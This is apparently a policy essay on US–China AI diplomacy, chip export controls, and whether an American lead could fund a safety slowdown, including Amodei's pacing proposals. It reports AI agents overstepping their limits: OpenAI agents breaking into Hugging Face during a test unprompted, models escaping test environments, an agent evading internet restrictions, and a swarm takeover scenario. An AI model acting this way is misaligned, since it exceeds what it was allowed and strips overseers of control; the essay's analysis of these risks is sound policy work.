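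Chip policy and the AI talks have so far proceeded separately. The November rule did not stop the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi made no public threat of retaliation there, according to the Financial Times analysis summarised by Oikonomikos Tachydromos, a Greek business newspaper. China's commerce ministry had threatened to retaliate. The same analysis suggests that Beijing could respond selectively, for example by penalising particular American technology companies, because new limits on minerals might wreck the truce and strengthen those in Washington who want a harder line. It also says Xi is betting that Trump will hold back further restrictions. If Trump imposes them, China could easily suspend the AI dialogue.

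### Why these agreements happened

Trump's administration refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025 but set up a dialogue with China in September 2026. It talked about winning on both occasions, so the idea that America must win cannot explain the change. The most likely causes are the trade truce, the attacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026, and American domestic politics.

After their 2025 dispute over rare earths, the United States and China agreed a truce that suspended several measures until 10 November 2026, including the American rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. In September 2026 they extended the truce by two months and agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. NDTV's *$30-Billion Tariff Cut, AI Dialogue* presents the AI dialogue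 as one item in this mainly economic package. The truce explains why the talks took place and why Bessent led them, but not why AI was on the agenda, since the original 2025 truce set up no AI dialogue.

The attacks may be a better explanation. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 700 agents had taken part. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. A similar attack on a Chinese company could easily have been mistaken for an American operation, and a warning channel should prevent that kind of misunderstanding. Li's commentary also cites models that escaped their test environments as a reason for the two countries to cooperate.

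The delegations were already discussing powerful models in Beijing in May, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the attacks cannot have started the talks. It seems more likely that the attacks changed what the talks covered. In May the main worry was that criminals or terrorists would get hold of a model. By September the Americans were proposing alerts for incidents, which could include those involving a model that nobody had stolen or misused.

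Domestic politics is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Trump agreed to the dialogue six weeks before the midterm elections, when polls showed that most voters wanted stricter AI rules. But he campaigned on leaving AI "exactly where it is", which a president looking for credit on safety would hardly have done. After the Democrats won control of Congress, he began to speak of "moderate regulations", which might reflect the result, but he gave his speech against regulation that same week, so neither remark is strong evidence.

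Pressure on him may grow. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humans could lose control to superintelligence, according to VOA. Wang placed the "AI War" advertisement in 2025, when he was head of Scale AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

The emphasis on winning has probably had more effect on what the agreements leave out than on whether they were reached. A government that fears second place would refuse to limit compute while its lead depends on having more of it. But so would a government that wanted to protect its companies' profits, and Trump's own explanation was about trillions of dollars. Biden's record is another reason to question how much the emphasis on winning matters. He talked less about winning and supported safety rules at home,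 yet he neither obtained limits on development from China nor offered any that would have held back American laboratories. Even if American leaders stopped talking about a race, verification would still be difficult and China would still be reluctant to accept limits while it is behind.

### The meeting in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne reports that the final tariff cuts and the future of the truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, will probably be decided there. The summit itself is unlikely to produce rules on AI. According to Stan, the United States has asked the G20 not to govern the technology. Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that Washington had stripped down the agenda.

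It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue has properly begun. The Korea Times took the "next exchange" promised for November to mean the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the dialogue has consisted of one conversation at a trade negotiation and part of an hour-long meeting between the leaders, with no published agenda for specialists. The warning channel would become usable if both governments issued a statement in Miami that defined an incident and named the officials who would report one. If China confirmed what Bessent said about military decisions, his account would become a commitment that others could hold Beijing to.

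## Whether a lead can be used to slow down

A country well ahead in AI could pause to test its systems and still be ahead when it resumed. It might also negotiate better terms with a rival that had little hope of catching up. If so, people who fear China and people who fear losing control of AI should both want America to have a wide lead. Dario Amodei made the best-known case for this in September 2026.

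### What Amodei would slow

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, for two reasons. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it helps build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also convinced him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

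He wants companies to keep training models but take enough time over each one to make it safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. He thinks "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. He saw little point in a pause in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. This suggests that a country should save its lead until models are capable enough for the extra time to be useful.

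Amodei's plan has three steps. First, evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and speed limits, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement in the essay, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei models on the American–Soviet missile talks.

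According to Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei also says pacing should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If they slowed by more than that, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks the Americans had avoided. He adds, in an argument close to the survival claim, that even if those projects went well, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

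Chip controls are central to the plan because a longer lead allows a longer delay. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop unauthorised distillation, and protect models better against theft.

Amodei's sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". But it asks Congress, among other rules, to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, as Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*. Amodei also backs the three chip bills before Congress and argues that America is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

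### How much delay a lead allows

Suppose the United States leads by *m* months and China keeps its pace. If American companies stop completely, China draws level after *m* months. If they slow to a fraction *f* of their normal speed, the lead lasts

*m* / (1 − *f*)

months. At half speed, a seven-month lead lasts 14 months. But American companies then make only seven months of progress in that time, so they have still gained seven months of delay. However they spread it out, the delay can't exceed *m*.

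Under the proposed waiting period, if building each generation of models takes six months and companies then wait three, they make eight months of progress a year and lose four. At that rate, a seven-month lead would last 21 months. This overstates the loss, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

Amodei put the lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months in November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even a 12-month lead would only match the low end of the "year or two" he hopes to gain. In May 2026 Anthropic described a future in which tighter controls give democracies a commanding lead by 2028. The Decoder reports that the company put this lead at 12 to 24 months, which would be long enough for the slowdown he wants. But Amodei thinks the danger could become serious within a year, so a lead that arrives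 in 2028 may come too late to help.

A government that accepts the survival claim can't use its whole lead to slow down. If it leads by *m* months and needs to stay at least *r* months ahead to be safe, it can delay by only *m* − *r* months. With a lead of seven months and a reserve of six, it can delay by one month. A government that is more afraid of a rival close behind will want a larger lead but use less of it to slow down.

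### What copying does to the lead

Chinese companies learn from American ones, which shortens the American lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American advances. The calculation starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. On past trends, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute thinks distillation closes about half of that gap.

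These figures also give a rough idea of how much chip policy can change the lead. A ratio of sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months. The table uses that rate to calculate the lead.

| Situation | American compute as a multiple of China's | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present estimate | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| American laboratories give up half their compute, or Chinese ones double theirs | 8 | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
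| Chinese laboratories lose a quarter of their compute | 21 | 14.3 months | 7.2 months |

Chips rented abroad could supply about a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026. Losing that quarter would lengthen America's lead by less than a month, while halving what Chinese companies gain by copying would lengthen it by more than three months. On these figures, better security at American laboratories would lengthen the lead more than the new rule on remote access would, though selling China enough chips to double its compute would shorten it by about a month and a half.

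Giving up compute is also an inefficient way to slow down. The United States would have to give up about 92% of its compute to delay its own progress by a year, and it would lose almost all of its lead. All these results assume that the past relation between compute and progress continues, which may not be true if AI takes over AI research.

But the limit of *m* months assumes that China keeps its pace, and a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. Suppose copying always halves China's lag. If America stopped for six months, China's lag without copying would fall from 13 months to seven, and its actual lag would fall from 6.5 months to 3.5. America would lose three months of its lead instead of six, and it would have to stop for 13 months before China caught up. ChinaTalk similarly argues that limits on compute or on automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not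 eliminate it.

This is the best reason to think America could slow down without an agreement, but it depends heavily on how companies copy. If they can keep learning from models that are already public, a pause gives them time to catch up. ChinaTalk also argues that copying includes more than distillation, since companies that wait can buy good training data much more cheaply.

Theft could end a lead at once. A company that stole a model's weights would have the model without needing the chips to train it. Publishing the weights has the same effect and is legal. If an American company released an open model three months behind the best closed one, any Chinese developer could use it to stay within three months of the lead, and America could not safely pause for longer than that.

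American companies are trying to make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning their models write out before answering. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find ways around it. Code is especially hard to protect, because customers have to see the code they pay for and copiers can test whether it works. Coding is also the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

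Companies could instead keep building at full speed and hold back each new model for longer. ChinaTalk argues that this would preserve the lead or even widen it, because Chinese companies would have only older models to learn from. Waiting would also allow more testing before the public got access. But it would do less to prevent a loss of control, because it wouldn't slow progress inside the laboratories, and models can do harm before they are released. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

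### A slowdown that both countries share

If both countries slow by the same amount, the lead stays the same and the delay can be much longer than *m*. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare for such a joint slowdown in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and the total later passed 1,300.

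The letter asks the government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Fortune (2026), the letter says the world lacks these tools. This request is easier to accept than Amodei's plan, because someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake today might still want to be able to arrange one later. The request also doesn't depend on America being ahead.

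The letter leaves most of the details open. The Institute for Progress recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. Verification is a large obstacle. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count the missiles limited by the talks Amodei cites, but they can't measure how fast AI improves itself.

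Companies in the same country also need to coordinate a slowdown. They are often only a few months apart, so a company that slows down alone can use much less of the national lead than all of them could together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI developers that a slowdown may be needed but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. An American law could solve this problem without China's consent.

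### Bargaining from strength

Several people who want a wide lead would use it mainly to bargain with China. The economics blog Noahpinion argues that China is much more likely to cooperate on AI safety if American capabilities are comfortably ahead. McGuire wants to widen the lead for a similar reason, and in the meantime would keep the dialogue with China narrow and put as much pressure on it as possible.

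Jake Sullivan favours managed competition: competing hard while keeping the rivalry from becoming a disaster. The Biden administration tried this when it tightened chip controls and also obtained China's statement on human control of nuclear weapons decisions. This shows pressure need not end all cooperation, though a limit on AI development would be much harder to agree on.

Dodge and Hochberg are more pessimistic and argue that Beijing would exploit any agreement. If they are right, a lead can let America slow down alone but can't help it get a reliable promise from China. Their objection is strongest against limits on training, which are hard to verify. It is weaker against an incident hotline, because abusing one would gain China little and do America little harm.

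A wide lead may also make a deal less attractive to China. In the game-theory example above, a laggard had little reason to keep an agreement that preserved the leader's advantage. The leader could offer something in return, and chips are the obvious choice for China. But Amodei wants to maintain export controls and McGuire wants to keep up the pressure, which leaves them with threats and few rewards to offer. If Washington did trade chips for restraint, it would give up part of the lead that was supposed to make restraint possible.

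The New Indian Express uses the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a leader pauses while the laggard sprints. It says China would stop sprinting if it became more afraid of a catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply would not have this effect. Chip controls might still make the sprint fail, but evidence about accidents might make Chinese leaders want to slow down. The newspaper complains that Amodei gives three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing such evidence with Beijing.

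### The lead as a source of distrust

Some critics think that pursuing a lead destroys the trust a shared slowdown needs. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he argues that an overwhelming American lead could bring on the emergency it was meant to give America time to avoid. If Beijing thought it was running out of time to act, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort.

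Bauschard also asks what kind of lead would matter. A country can have the best model and still be behind in robots, factories or electricity, so a seven-month lead in models does not imply a seven-month lead in drones. If China's factories could turn a slightly older model into weapons faster than America's could use a better one, America would have less time to spare than its lead in models suggests.

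In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci accepts that Amodei's arguments for export controls may be sound, but thinks it unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate. He suggests emphasising what both countries stand to lose. A change of tone would be easy but would probably not achieve much on its own, because Beijing has mostly retaliated against licences and blacklists rather than rhetoric.

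### Trump and Beijing respond

Donald Trump rejected the proposal on 13 September, the day after Amodei published it. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, according to CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, which credits Reuters. He also called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when business leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

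Trump rejected the premise that AI is dangerous enough to make extra time worth having, though he did not dispute that America was ahead. If he were right about the danger, slowing down would waste the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. The title implies that China would gain whatever America gave up, which is true only if China keeps up its own pace and learns as much from a slower leader as from a faster one.

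China's Foreign Ministry responded with a post on X calling for an "open, inclusive" approach to AI and an end to "fear-mongering and confrontation". The ministry rejected the premise that China is a threat which others must keep behind them for everyone's safety, though it did not deny that AI was dangerous. To anyone who rejects that premise, a slowdown that protects America's lead is just another way to hold China back.

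State media put this more harshly. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", a phrase that Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* wrongly attributes to Xi Jinping. China Daily described the plan as partly an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But China Daily also said the two countries should cooperate on dangers that neither can manage alone, and Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

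Amodei's plan needs at least Washington to accept both the race and the danger, but Trump accepted the race and dismissed the danger. Beijing took the danger more seriously than he did, but it objected to the race. A shared slowdown would also require Beijing to believe that America would restrain itself and not only China.

### Has any leader slowed down?

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy applies Amodei's argument about countries to a company, and it shows the argument's main weakness. A promise to slow down only when well ahead has no effect in a close race, when the temptation to neglect safety is greatest.

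OpenAI slowed down after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September another agent got past restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Later that month it shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. These decisions had commercial costs, but OpenAI made them after something had gone wrong. They show that a leading company will stop in response to an accident, but are weaker evidence that it would stop to prevent one.

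Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence. The company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and it now waits 14 days before letting a newly trained frontier model help with research on future ones, except for safety work. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require, which suggests how long he thinks a company can wait when acting alone.

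Not all of Anthropic's competitors waited. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Investors seem to have tolerated the delay, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. But they may have expected a six-week delay to do little harm, and a company that has just gone public also benefits from looking responsible.

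These pauses show that a leading developer can stop a training run and restart it without losing its business, but not that a state would do the same. A company that falls behind can win back its customers, whereas a government that accepts the survival claim thinks it would lose its independence for good. The companies also slowed by only weeks, while Amodei hopes for a slowdown of a year or two. They did not have to trust Beijing either, because their country stayed ahead while one company paused.

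There is some evidence that Washington is willing to hold back its own leading companies while it believes it is in a race. By July 2026, Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with American export controls, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune. These measures restricted who could use finished models but did not stop the companies from building better ones.

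The United States also accepted limits while ahead in the nuclear arms race. The 1963 test ban covered the atmosphere, space and the sea, but both superpowers kept testing underground, where violations would have been harder to detect, and kept developing new weapons. The ban is a precedent for a leader giving up a dangerous practice that both sides can observe, but slowing AI development itself would require much more.
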